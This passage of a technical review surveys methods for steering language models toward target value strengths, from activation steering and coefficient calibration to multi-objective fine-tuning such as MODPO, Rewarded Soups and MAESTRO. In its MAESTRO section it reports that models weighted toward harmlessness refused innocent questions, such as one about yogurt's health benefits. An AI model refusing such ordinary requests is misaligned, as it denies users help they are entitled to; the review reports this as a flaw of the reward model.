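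ArmoRM supplied both the scores used to train the value function and the scores used to measure success. The test therefore measures how well Pre-Control reaches targets as scored by ArmoRM, and if ArmoRM rates responses as more helpful just because they are longer, the value function learns the same error. The comparison also puts prompting at a disadvantage, because the prompt described the scale in general terms but gave the model no way to learn which responses ArmoRM would score 2 for verbosity.

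Pre-Control can lower scores as well as raise them. In one published example, a user asked what a sentence about backup power in a data centre meant. The unsteered model explained it phrase by phrase, listed the equipment involved and added a summary, and scored 4, 4, 4, 3, 3. With a target of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, Pre-Control produced two sentences that matched the target, although few users would ask for less correctness.

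The extra computation is moderate. Generating 434 responses took 0.09 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 0.02 for the unsteered model.

### Other uses of the error

The distance to a target can also serve as a penalty in fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B this way to control only reading difficulty and formality. In each training request, the model had to change one of the two and leave the other alone. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.300 to 0.119, while choosing the best of 128 attempts from the original model reduced it only to 0.210.

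Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Training on side effects alone cut them to 0.025, but the model then missed the requested change by more than if it had returned the text untouched. The objective therefore has to include both side effects and the error in the requested change.

The researchers also tested requests to change both attributes, before and after training. Before training, side effects were worse when the attributes had to move in opposite directions (0.330) than in the same direction (0.216). After training, the figures were almost equal, at 0.317 for opposite directions and 0.322 for the same direction. The researchers take this as a sign of more independent control, but the gap closed almost entirely because side effects got worse for requests to move both in the same direction.

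A target can also apply to the hidden state instead of the text, as in Che and Wu's method. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) choose a set point along a steering vector at each layer. Their method measures where the hidden state lies along the vector and pushes it toward the set point in proportion to the gap. Raising the set point made a concept appear in more of the stories that began "Once upon a time", but the relation between the set point and the output differed between concepts. They also describe steering several concepts this way, but support this only with example outputs.

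*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a known weakness of making the push proportional to the gap between the state and its target. The push shrinks as the gap does, so if the rest of the model keeps pulling the state back, the two forces balance before the state reaches the target. Adding a push based on the sum of past errors solves this, because the sum keeps growing, and the push with it, until the gap closes.

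### Calibrating several controls together

A developer can also correct ordinary prompts and steering vectors by measuring their effects and adjusting their settings. For example, in pilot runs for *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026), models wrote texts that were too short, especially at easy reading levels. The paper's software therefore multiplies the requested length by 1.4 at the easiest level, requesting 420 words to get about 300.

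Steering vectors allow similar adjustments. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds the range of coefficients over which each vector works best and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the coefficient that gives a chosen level of coherence by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Both procedures handle one vector at a time, so neither accounts for cross-effects. With several controls, a developer has to measure all the effects and solve for the settings jointly:

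1. Run the model on a set of prompts with every control off, and score all the values that matter, including those that should stay the same.
2. Switch on one control at a moderate setting, score all the values again, and divide each change by the setting. Do this for every control.
3. Solve for the coefficients that should produce all the requested changes at once.
4. Test those coefficients together on new prompts.
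5. Convert any remaining error into a further correction, add it to the coefficients, and test again.

In the invented example with controls A and B, setting each coefficient separately to 1.5 missed the requested changes of +3.0 and +1.5. If *a* and *b* are the two coefficients, the four measured effects give these requirements:

2.0*a* − 0.6*b* = 3.0

−0.8*a* + 1.0*b* = 1.5

The solution is *a* = 3.9 / 1.52 ≈ 2.57 and *b* = 5.4 / 1.52 ≈ 3.55. The second coefficient more than doubles because control B must produce the requested 1.5 and also offset the 2.05 that control A now subtracts from concept B.

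The job request specifies only two changes, more emphasis on family and less on tradition, but it requires three controls. A developer also needs a control for ambition to cancel the effect that the other two have on it.

Measuring five controls one at a time takes six sets of outputs, whereas testing every combination of seven settings for each would take 16,807. Six sets are enough only if the controls' effects add up and grow in proportion to their coefficients. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) tested a full grid of coefficients for two vectors, one for formality and one for conceptual difficulty. Both scores changed smoothly across the grid, and raising either coefficient also tended to raise the other score, which is the kind of cross-effect the equations can correct.

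In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B for care, fairness and sanctity, and found that its behaviour changed almost linearly with the steering coefficient, with different slopes for different values. However, they chose the steering layer by how well behaviour followed the coefficient, so the effect may be less regular at an arbitrary layer.

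### When the corrected settings go too far

Coefficients of 2.57 and 3.55 produce the target values exactly only if the effects stay linear, and they move the model further from the conditions under which the developer measured those effects. If the controls are steering vectors with the angle and lengths that the example implies, these coefficients shift the hidden state 1.8 times as far as setting both to 1.5. That may be far enough for the effects to level off or the text to be damaged.

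Suppose the new test gives changes of +2.6 and +1.9, so concept A is 0.4 too low and concept B is 0.4 too high. Solving the same equations for this error gives corrections of +0.11 and −0.32, so the next settings to test are about 2.67 and 3.24. If the errors don't shrink after a round or two, the developer should measure the effects again around the current settings, because the original slopes no longer apply.

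Large coefficients also magnify measurement errors. If one unit of control B lowers concept A by 0.9 rather than the measured 0.6, the corrected settings leave concept A about 1.1 points short of its target. If the cross-effects were twice as strong as in the example, the equations would give coefficients of 60 and 97.5, which are too large for any model. In that case, a developer can cap the coefficients and choose the settings within the cap that minimize the weighted squared error. The weights *wᵢ* determine which value misses its target by more.

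Some controls don't fit a linear table at all. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns among five traits:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily with the coefficient until the output suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, middle settings made performance worse, and high ones produced a new and different behaviour.
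- For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour, without putting another in its place.

Neither the length of a vector nor the accuracy of its classifier predicted which pattern the vector would follow. Solving the equations can't make a control produce an effect that it doesn't produce at any setting.

Building a steering vector from more examples may widen the range of coefficients at which it works. For a "vegan" persona, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that vectors built from small sets of examples worked best at low coefficients, while the effect of vectors built from larger sets kept growing as the coefficient rose, until the output broke down.

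### Correcting one response at a time

Calibration makes the average response meet the target, but individual responses still vary around it. To correct a single response, the software has to measure that response and change it.

Zhou and colleagues steered text to a target reading difficulty, which they measured as the average of four readability formulas. The target was a band, such as school grades 8 to 10. If a passage fell outside the band, the software prompted a language model to replace words or restructure sentences. The software kept the edit only if the passage moved into the band or closer to its centre, and if enough of the original names, numbers and keywords remained. It stopped after five rounds at most.

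A single prompt hit the band in 21% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. The loop hit it in 93% to 99%, after fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompts produced new passages while the loop edited existing ones. But for the two models used in both tests, success rates rose from 32% to 93% and from 21% to 99%.

The researchers call these figures "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty, because the software edits each passage until the same formula that defines success gives the target number. Nobody checked whether readers found the passages easier or harder. The content check would not catch an edit that turned a 20% increase into a decrease.

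Pre-Control can also run in rounds. The researchers gave the model its previous response, asked it to answer the question again, and steered the new attempt. By the third round, nearly 80 responses from a test set of at most 519 had matched the target of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 at least once. Prompting also improved in the second round and then levelled off, so part of Pre-Control's improvement probably comes from having another try.

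A loop that controls several values should accept an edit only if it lowers the total weighted error. Otherwise, an edit that adds concern for the family could pass while also adding too much tradition. The loop would also need a judge model in place of the readability formulas, and a second judge for the final result. Targets at the ends of a scale may still be difficult. In Zhou and colleagues' test, control was tightest at the middle levels, and passages at the lowest and highest levels remained harder to read than the centre of their target bands. The job request sets family at 4 out of 4, so a response can miss that target only by scoring too low.

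## Training models to follow weights over rewards

A correction loop has to measure and repair every response, whereas fine-tuning can build the trade-off between values into the model's parameters. Most research on this uses preference weights, so a request for "80% harmless, 20% helpful" sets how much each quality matters relative to the other, not how strongly the response shows either one.

### Linear scalarization and the Pareto front

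Linear scalarization turns several rewards into one number by a weighted sum:

*R*(*y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*y*) + …

Training then maximizes the average of *R*, usually minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty discourages odd texts that the reward models score too highly.

A result is Pareto optimal if no other achievable result is better on one reward and at least as good on all the others. The Pareto front is the set of all such results. The four drafts of feedback on a novel scored (6, 4), (3, 2), (9, 3) and (7, 8) for kindness and candour. Only the last two are on the front, because the (7, 8) draft beats the first two on both.

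Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that if every weight is positive, the response with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, because any response that improved one reward without lowering the others would have a higher sum. This is awkward for anyone who wants set strengths. The draft with 6 and 4 exactly meets a request for those intensities, but no positive weights will select it while the draft with 7 and 8 is available.

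### Why equal weights need not give a balanced response

Suppose the best achievable pairs of rewards lie on a quarter circle, *r*₁² + *r*₂² = 1. The point with the highest weighted sum then lies in the direction of the weights:

(*r*₁, *r*₂) = (*w*₁, *w*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

Equal weights give a balanced result of (0.71, 0.71). Now suppose the second reward model reports its scores on a scale three times larger. Training maximizes 0.5*r*₁ + 0.5 × 3*r*₂, and the best point moves to (1, 3)/√10, or (0.32, 0.95) on the original scale. The second quality is now three times as strong as the first, even though the user's request and the available responses haven't changed. The user would have to ask for 75/25 to restore the balance.

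The result also depends on the shape of the front. On a straight front, *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 1, weights of 51/49 select (1, 0) and weights of 49/51 select (0, 1). At 50/50 every point ties, so the weights don't determine the result.

Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards cannot reach some points on a Pareto front, whatever the weights. Suppose a model can write three responses, with rewards of (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). The middle one is Pareto optimal because neither of the others scores higher on both rewards. If the first reward has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are *w*, 0.45 and 1 − *w*. At least one of *w* and 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or more, so the middle response never has the highest sum.

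*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains geometrically why maximizing a weighted sum of rewards can't reach results where the Pareto front bends inwards. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximizing the sum pushes that line outwards until it last touches the set of achievable results, which can't happen inside the bend.

A model that alternates between the two extreme responses averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both rewards than the middle response's (0.45, 0.45). If only averages count, the middle response is no longer on the Pareto front. Lee and colleagues note that when models can mix freely between behaviours, the set of achievable averages is convex and weighted sums can reach the whole front. But a person who reads only one response still gets all of one quality and none of the other, such as a writer who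 receives only praise or only criticism.

Other ways of combining rewards can select the middle response. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) mentions the ε-constraint method, which maximizes one reward while requiring a minimum for the others. Maximizing the first reward with a minimum of 0.4 for the second gives (0.45, 0.45). This method requires extra tuning because somebody has to choose the minimum.

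Nonlinear combinations have also proved hard to train. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training on reward scores in small steps. One version focused training most on whichever objective was doing worst. In theory these methods could reach the dents, but in practice they all failed.

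*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a line that starts at the best possible score on every reward and passes through a point set by the weights. With rewards from 0 to 1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the line runs from (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2), so the second reward falls short of its maximum by four times as much as the first. The method fine-tunes a separate model on high-scoring examples close to the line. With equal weights, the line passes through (0.45, 0.45), so this method would pick the response that a weighted sum can't. It outperformed five other methods on two alignment tasks.

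### Even steps along the front

Evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes how a small change in weight can move the result far along the front in one region, while a large change hardly moves it in another.

Their correction measures distance along the front. If *f*(*w*) is the point that weight *w* selects, the distance covered between weight 0 and weight *w* is:

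*s*(*w*) = ∫₀ʷ ‖*f*′(*p*)‖ d*p*

Dividing by the total length gives the fraction of the front covered, Φ(*w*) = *s*(*w*)/*s*(1). To place a model at a chosen fraction *q*, the developer uses the weight for which Φ(*w*) = *q*.

Nobody knows Φ before training, so SURF estimates it in rounds:

1. Train a model at each of several evenly spaced weights for a limited number of steps.
2. Measure the rewards of each model and add up the distances between neighbours.
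3. Fit a smooth curve through these distances to estimate Φ, and blend it with the previous estimate.
4. Use the new estimate to choose weights that should be evenly spaced along the front, and continue training from the existing models.

Suppose weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 give rewards of (0, 1), (0.1, 0.95) and (1, 0). The distances between consecutive points are 0.11 and 1.31, so raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 covers only 8% of the front. If straight lines connect the points, the middle of the front is at a weight of about 0.73.

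Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on summaries of Reddit posts using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. With the same training budget, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring results was 65% of the average gap with evenly spaced weights and 30% with SURF. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but it varied so much between batches of 64 prompts that it is weak evidence on its own.

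Users can also ask SURF for a position, such as 30% of the way along the front. This is more meaningful than a weight of 30%, but the distance still depends on the scales of the rewards. SURF also can't reach points in a dent in the front if the underlying sum can't reach them. To address this, Jiang and colleagues combined SURF with Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. The combination gave more even spacing on two artificial fronts. For the three responses above, with equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.5, 0.275 and 0.5, so this method chooses the middle response.

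### One model for each weighting

The most direct method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), trains a separate model for every set of weights. Each model trains on exactly the weighted sum of rewards it will be used for, so researchers often use MORLHF as the standard of comparison for other methods. But training so many models takes a lot of computing time. Lee and colleagues needed 102 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to train a seven-billion-parameter model for eleven weightings of two rewards.

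A cheaper variant, MODPO, avoids reinforcement learning. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. MODPO takes its pairs from one objective and gets the difference *m* in the second reward from a reward model. Write *d* for how much training has shifted the log-probabilities in favour of the preferred response, and *β* for the strength of the penalty on drifting. MODPO applies the usual DPO loss to:

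*z* = [*βd* − (1 − *w*)*m*] / *w*

Training drives *z* towards the difference in the first reward, Δ*r*₁. Rearranging gives *βd* = *w*Δ*r*₁ + (1 − *w*)*m*, so the model learns to prefer responses according to the weighted sum of the two differences.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two objectives favored different responses in the same pair before training. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed in only 3% of pairs in the human-rated HelpSteer dataset, and MODPO raised both rewards at every weight. People who want helpful answers and people who want correct ones can therefore use the same model and don't need an adjustable weight between the two. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed in 77% of pairs, and the weight traded one for the other as intended.

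The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied the ratings. Helpfulness and truthfulness disagreed in only 19% of pairs, but every trained model scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model, partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with limits on repetition, the average length more than halved and both rewards rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A weight can therefore give different results depending on settings unrelated to the user's request. Tsoi and Dönmez say the weight does control the output but doesn't guarantee a particular result.

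Conflicts between values in the training pairs also make the models worse. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions on safety. They built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The fronts moved steadily downwards as conflicts increased, for both MODPO and merged DPO models. With 90% conflict, the merged models were hardly better than the starting model.

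Removing the conflicts also had the drawback of narrowing the range of results that the weights could reach. A pair on which both objectives agree favours the same response at any weighting, so only conflicting pairs can train a model to respond differently to weightings of 80/20 and 20/80.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write a third response that beats both originals on both objectives, then train on it. This raised average rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, but it doesn't make the model follow the requested weights more accurately.

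### Merging the parameters of single-reward experts

Rewarded Soups reduces the cost to one training run per reward. It trains an expert model for each reward and averages their parameters in the proportions the user requests:

*θ* = *w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ + …

The experts must have the same architecture and starting point. With two experts, any weighting is available after two training runs, which took Lee and colleagues 18.5 GPU hours. The mixtures in between are not themselves trained, so the method assumes that a model with parameters halfway between those of two experts will behave as a good compromise between them.

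Bone Soups trains each expert on a mix of rewards instead of a single one, for example at 70/30 and 30/70, so each has already learned something about the compromise before merging. It then adjusts the merging weights to account for these mixtures. To get 60/40, it would use 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second, since 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the training mixture. The fronts collapsed when the experts were trained at 60/40 and 40/60, the setting that the method's developers recommend.

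Tsoi and Dönmez measured how much merged models differ from models trained directly at the requested weight. They trained a family of MODPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For targets halfway between two trained weights, such as 0.3, they compared merging the two neighbouring models with using just one of them. They scored helpfulness with a reward model and harmfulness with a cost model.

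| Method | Average gap in reward | Average gap in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Nearest of six trained models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three trained models | 2.01 | 2.79 |

Merging came closest overall, but its helpfulness was far off at a target of 0.9. The researchers detected no difference from direct training in five of ten comparisons, which doesn't prove that the models were equivalent. They recommend direct training when the exact behaviour at a weight matters.

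These merges covered short distances between similar models, and merging across the whole front is riskier. In the Reddit test by Jiang and colleagues, averaging two single-reward experts did much worse than training at evenly spaced weights. With averaging, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about 160 times the smallest, so nearly all the change in behaviour occurred over a narrow range of weights.

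### Interference between merged experts

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, attribute the weakness of merged models to interference. Each expert is the starting model plus a parameter change, *θᵢ*. Merging adds these changes together, so if the change for helpfulness also alters parameters that matter for harmlessness, the merged model loses some harmlessness. This cross-effect in the parameters is similar to the one between steering vectors in the hidden state.

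They measure interference between values *i* and *j* by multiplying two gradients, the directions in which each training loss rises fastest:

*I* = average of ∇*Lᵢ* · ∇*Lⱼ*

They treat a large product as evidence of strong interference, but training for one value harms the other only when the product is negative. A positive product means that a small step that helps one value also helps the other. Their remedy aims to make the changes independent, so it may also remove overlap that was helping.

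The method, called MVA, trains the experts one after another. Each new expert minimizes:

DPO loss for value *i* + *α* × (dependence between *θᵢ* and each earlier change)

The dependence term is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistical measure that detects both linear and nonlinear relations. In a direct comparison, it worked better than requiring the changes to be at right angles to each other.

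MVA then drops the rule that the merging coefficients must sum to one. Each coefficient can be anything from 0 to 1, so a developer can add both changes at full strength. MVA tries many combinations and keeps those that are Pareto-optimal on a validation set.

Xu and colleagues tested each part with Llama 2 7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The numbers are reward model scores.

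| Version | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Plain merging | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free coefficients only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independence term only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain comes from the independence term, which is good evidence that the experts' changes had been interfering with each other. Each expert alone still performed about as well as one trained without the term. The main tests cover two values, and a further test adds honesty. Like MAT-Steer's orthogonality term, the independence term may work less well for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle.

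Free coefficients also leave a user without a clear way to ask for a particular trade-off. Coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) both weight the two values equally but produce different models. MVA chooses between them by their rewards, which suits a developer who wants good trade-offs.

### Mixing the experts' predictions

A developer can also keep the experts separate and combine their predictions during text generation. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) does this with a method called MOD, which has a stronger theoretical basis than averaging parameters because it follows from the usual training objective.

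That objective is the average weighted reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. If *P*₀ is the starting model, the policy that maximizes the objective gives response *y* the probability:

*P*\*(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*) exp{[*w*₁*r*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*y*)] / *β*}

An expert trained on the first reward alone has *P*₁(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*) exp[*r*₁(*y*)/*β*], and the second expert has the same form with *r*₂. Raising each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives *P*₀ to the power *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is 1, times the same exponential. Therefore:

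*P*\*(*y*) ∝ *P*₁(*y*)^*w*₁ × *P*₂(*y*)^*w*₂

If both experts reached their optimum with the same *β*, their predictions contain everything needed for any weighting, and no further training is necessary.

The formula applies to whole responses, and there are too many to compare them all. MOD recasts the task as finding the response that is most likely under the starting model among those with a high enough reward. It approximates this search by choosing one token at a time from the mixed predictions. This makes MOD a form of weighted decoding, with the same calculation as the linear form of language model arithmetic. Every expert must run at every token, and all experts must share a vocabulary.

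The derivation guarantees the best policy for a weighted sum, so the sum's problems remain. A reward on a scale three times larger still has three times the effect at the same weight. The KL penalty does leave some probability for the balanced response among the three scoring (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). If the starting model finds them equally likely and *β* is 0.1, equal weights give probabilities of 38%, 23% and 38%. The balanced response is still the least likely, and a smaller *β* makes it rarer.

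### One model that reads the weights

The remaining methods train a single model to respond to weights given as input. A model without this training can also be given weights in a prompt, but it follows them poorly. *MATO* (2026) varied the weights of helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Trained methods, including MORLHF and MOD, gave smooth and well-spread fronts. Putting the same weights in an ordinary prompt gave higher rewards overall but a poor spread.

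Rewards-in-Context (RiC) trains a model on responses with their reward scores in the prompt, so the model learns what a response with given scores looks like. To use the model, a developer converts the user's weights into reward scores and writes them into the prompt. Gu, Wang and colleagues criticize this conversion because, with two rewards, any weight above one half is converted to the highest score in the data, and only the score for the other reward varies with the weights. Weights of 60/40 and 90/10 therefore give the same target score for the first reward.

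RiC's prompt is closer to a target vector than the weights are, because it specifies a level for each reward. But the model learns those levels as scored by particular reward models. When Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with different reward models, RiC's Pareto front collapsed, while models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of theirs.

Panacea puts the user's weights inside the model instead of in the prompt. It fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and uses the user's weights as some of the numbers that scale them, so changing the weights directly changes the model's calculations.

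MOC, the method that He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, propose, writes the weights before the prompt and adds a penalty for straying from them. If *p* is the list of weights and *R̄* the list of average rewards, training maximizes:

*c*₁ × (weighted PPO objective) − *c*₂ × max(0, MSE(*R̄*, *p*) − *φ*)

MSE is the mean squared difference, and *φ* is a tolerance. The software recalculates *c*₁ and *c*₂ at each step to find a direction that improves both terms, if one exists. For weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty pushes the average rewards towards 0.3 and 0.7, lowering a reward that is too high and raising one that is too low, so MOC has a stopping point that a plain weighted sum lacks.

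The stopping point makes sense only if a reward of 0.7 corresponds to what a user expects from a weight of 0.7. The two terms can also conflict, since the weighted objective still increases with every reward. And because the penalty uses average rewards, individual responses can have rewards far from the weights.

He and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simple game in which an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood. They trained plain PPO on weighted sums of the two rewards, from 10/90 to 90/10. Most of the resulting agents heavily favoured one activity, whereas MOC's stayed close to the requested proportions. The Pareto front may be nearly straight, since time spent fishing is lost to gathering wood, and that would explain the imbalance. But Jiang and colleagues got fairly even spacing from weighted sums in the same game, so the imbalance must also depend on the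 training set-up.

For language models, He and colleagues tested two pairs of values: humour and helpfulness, and harmlessness and helpfulness. They used Kendall's tau to check whether the results came in the same order as the weights. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs, as did MORLHF, though with only five weightings. Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96 respectively, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91. MOC's clearer advantage was the quality of its front, and it also kept its results in order for weightings not seen in training.

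### MAESTRO and the weightings a model serves worst

How well a model learns to follow weights depends heavily on which weights are used in training. Lee and colleagues drew theirs from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of weights that sum to one. Its parameters *α* control where the weights fall. With (1, 1), every split is equally likely; with (5, 5), most are near 50/50; and with (0.5, 0.5), most are near the extremes. Training near 50/50 worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Training near the extremes restored it.

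An average over all weightings can hide such failures. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted reward by one point for 90% of weightings and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training reinforces the change, even though people whose weightings fall in that 10% are worse off.

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, MAESTRO, therefore adds an adversary that chooses which weightings to practise:

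max over model parameters *θ*, min over *α*, of the average weighted reward

The user's weights go into the prompt in words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A short description of each objective follows, and then the question. Training repeats these steps:

1. The software draws weights for eight prompts from the current Dirichlet distribution, and the model answers them.
2. It compares each reward with the others in the batch and turns it into a number from 0 to 1, so that a reward with a larger scale can't dominate the adversary's choice.
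3. It adjusts *α* so that weightings with low weighted scores become more likely.
4. It draws weights for 64 new prompts from the adjusted distribution and updates the model with PPO.

The scale correction in the second step applies only to the adversary. The model still trains on the raw weighted sum, so a reward on a larger scale will still skew results in its favor, as on the quarter circle.

The tests used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The next table covers harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the size of the region of reward space that a method's results equal or beat, so a higher or wider front scores more. The last column gives each method's lowest weighted reward across the eleven weightings.

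| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Weighted reward, worst-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 101.94 | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO performed best and used the least compute. Its plotted front matched or exceeded that of MORLHF with less than a tenth of the compute. Its advantage over the other methods was also large for humour and helpfulness, where its hypervolume was 8.87, compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups. The comparison left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the published code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set.

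The benefit was much smaller for summaries, where the rewards were quality and faithfulness. MAESTRO's hypervolume was practically equal to that of Bone Soups (1.48 and 1.47), and Panacea and Bone Soups had higher average weighted rewards. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same response at every weighting, and even MORLHF produced only a slight spread. The two reward models ranked responses almost independently, so there was little conflict between them, and a response that is best on both rewards is best at every weighting.

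Some of what the model learned carried over to new objectives. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt to ask for a balance of humour and helpfulness. The model covered most of a front, and its range was four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. The ranking also held when they scored responses with reward models not used in training.

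That check exposed a problem with the harmlessness reward. On one dataset, models set to weight harmlessness most heavily refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored those refusals highly, but the new one penalized them. A user's setting of "90% harmless" therefore controls harmlessness only as the training reward model measures it.

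The starting model may also limit how far such training can spread the results. MO-ODPO, a related method, also writes weights into the prompt, but trains on which of two sampled responses has the higher weighted reward. When Lee and colleagues reproduced it on Llama 2 7B, its fronts stayed collapsed, although its developers had reported a good spread with a larger model and more fine-tuning.

### Covering the front and landing where the user asked

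Most of these results measure how much of the front a method covers, not whether users get the mixture they request. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which result, so it would stay the same if a model swapped its responses to requests for 80/20 and 20/80.

Average weighted reward depends on the request, but it measures how high a response scores, not how close it comes to a target. MAESTRO's adversary likewise finds weightings with low weighted rewards, but these may be low because the objectives are hard to satisfy together, not because the model failed to follow the request. Kendall's tau would detect the swapped responses, but like Spearman correlation, it doesn't measure how large the differences are.

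| Study | Main measures | Comparison with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Height of the front, win rates | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Hypervolume, average and worst weighted reward | Only through the weighted reward |
| He and colleagues | Order, hypervolume, spread | Order for language models, closeness to the requested proportions in the game |
| Jiang and colleagues | Evenness of steps | Evenness only, though a user can request a position on the front |
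| Tsoi and Dönmez | Gap from a model trained at the requested weight | Yes, with direct training as the standard |

Tsoi and Dönmez come closest to measuring accuracy for language models. But their standard is a model trained directly at a given weight, and that model can itself be unbalanced when the weights are 50/50.

A developer can partly close this gap by measuring what each weighting produces. After training one model that reads weights, they can generate responses at many weightings, have a judge model score the responses on each value, and use the weighting whose scores are closest to the target vector. This corrects for unequal scales and uneven steps, but the search can only find results that the model produces at some weighting. The feedback scoring 6 for kindness and 4 for candour lies below the front, so the search would return feedback that is kinder, more candid or both.

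The advice on the job abroad has the same difficulty. A small positive weight on ambition doesn't make training stop at level 2, and a weight of zero on tradition leaves it wherever the other rewards push it. Tsoi and Dönmez reversed the sign of a reward to make responses shorter. A developer could do the same for tradition, but training would then push it towards zero, or towards opposition, without stopping at 1. Among the trained methods, RiC and MOC are better suited to such a request because they work with reward levels. A developer could give them the levels 4, 2 and 1 directly, although their published tests start from weights that sum to one.

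## Matching a person's or a group's value profile

The person with the job offer abroad named three values and a strength for each. Few people could do that for every value that bears on a decision, but a questionnaire can produce the numbers. It also produces more numbers than a prompt or a set of steering vectors can handle well at once, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh pick the two values in the profile that matter most for each question a user asks.

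### From 57 answers to two values

The selection has five steps:

1. The user completes the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes someone, and the user rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them.
2. The software averages the ratings that belong to each of 19 Schwartz values, then subtracts the user's average over all the values. The result, *uᵥ*, is positive for a value that matters more to the user than their values do on average, and negative for one that matters less.
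3. When the user asks a question, a language model gives each value a relevance score *rᵥ* of 1 (central to the question), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant).
4. The software multiplies the two numbers: *sᵥ* = *uᵥ* · *rᵥ*
5. The two values with the highest products become the targets. If every relevance score is 0, as for a purely factual question, the model answers without steering.

Suppose a user's average over all 19 values is 4.0, and they ask about the job abroad. Five of their values might come out like this:

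| Value | Average rating | *uᵥ* | *rᵥ* | *sᵥ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Protecting nature | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence of action | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Achievement | 4.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tradition | 3.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The targets are caring and achievement. Protecting nature is the user's second most important value, but it is irrelevant to the question. Independence matters more to the user than achievement does, but it is excluded because it is only partly relevant.

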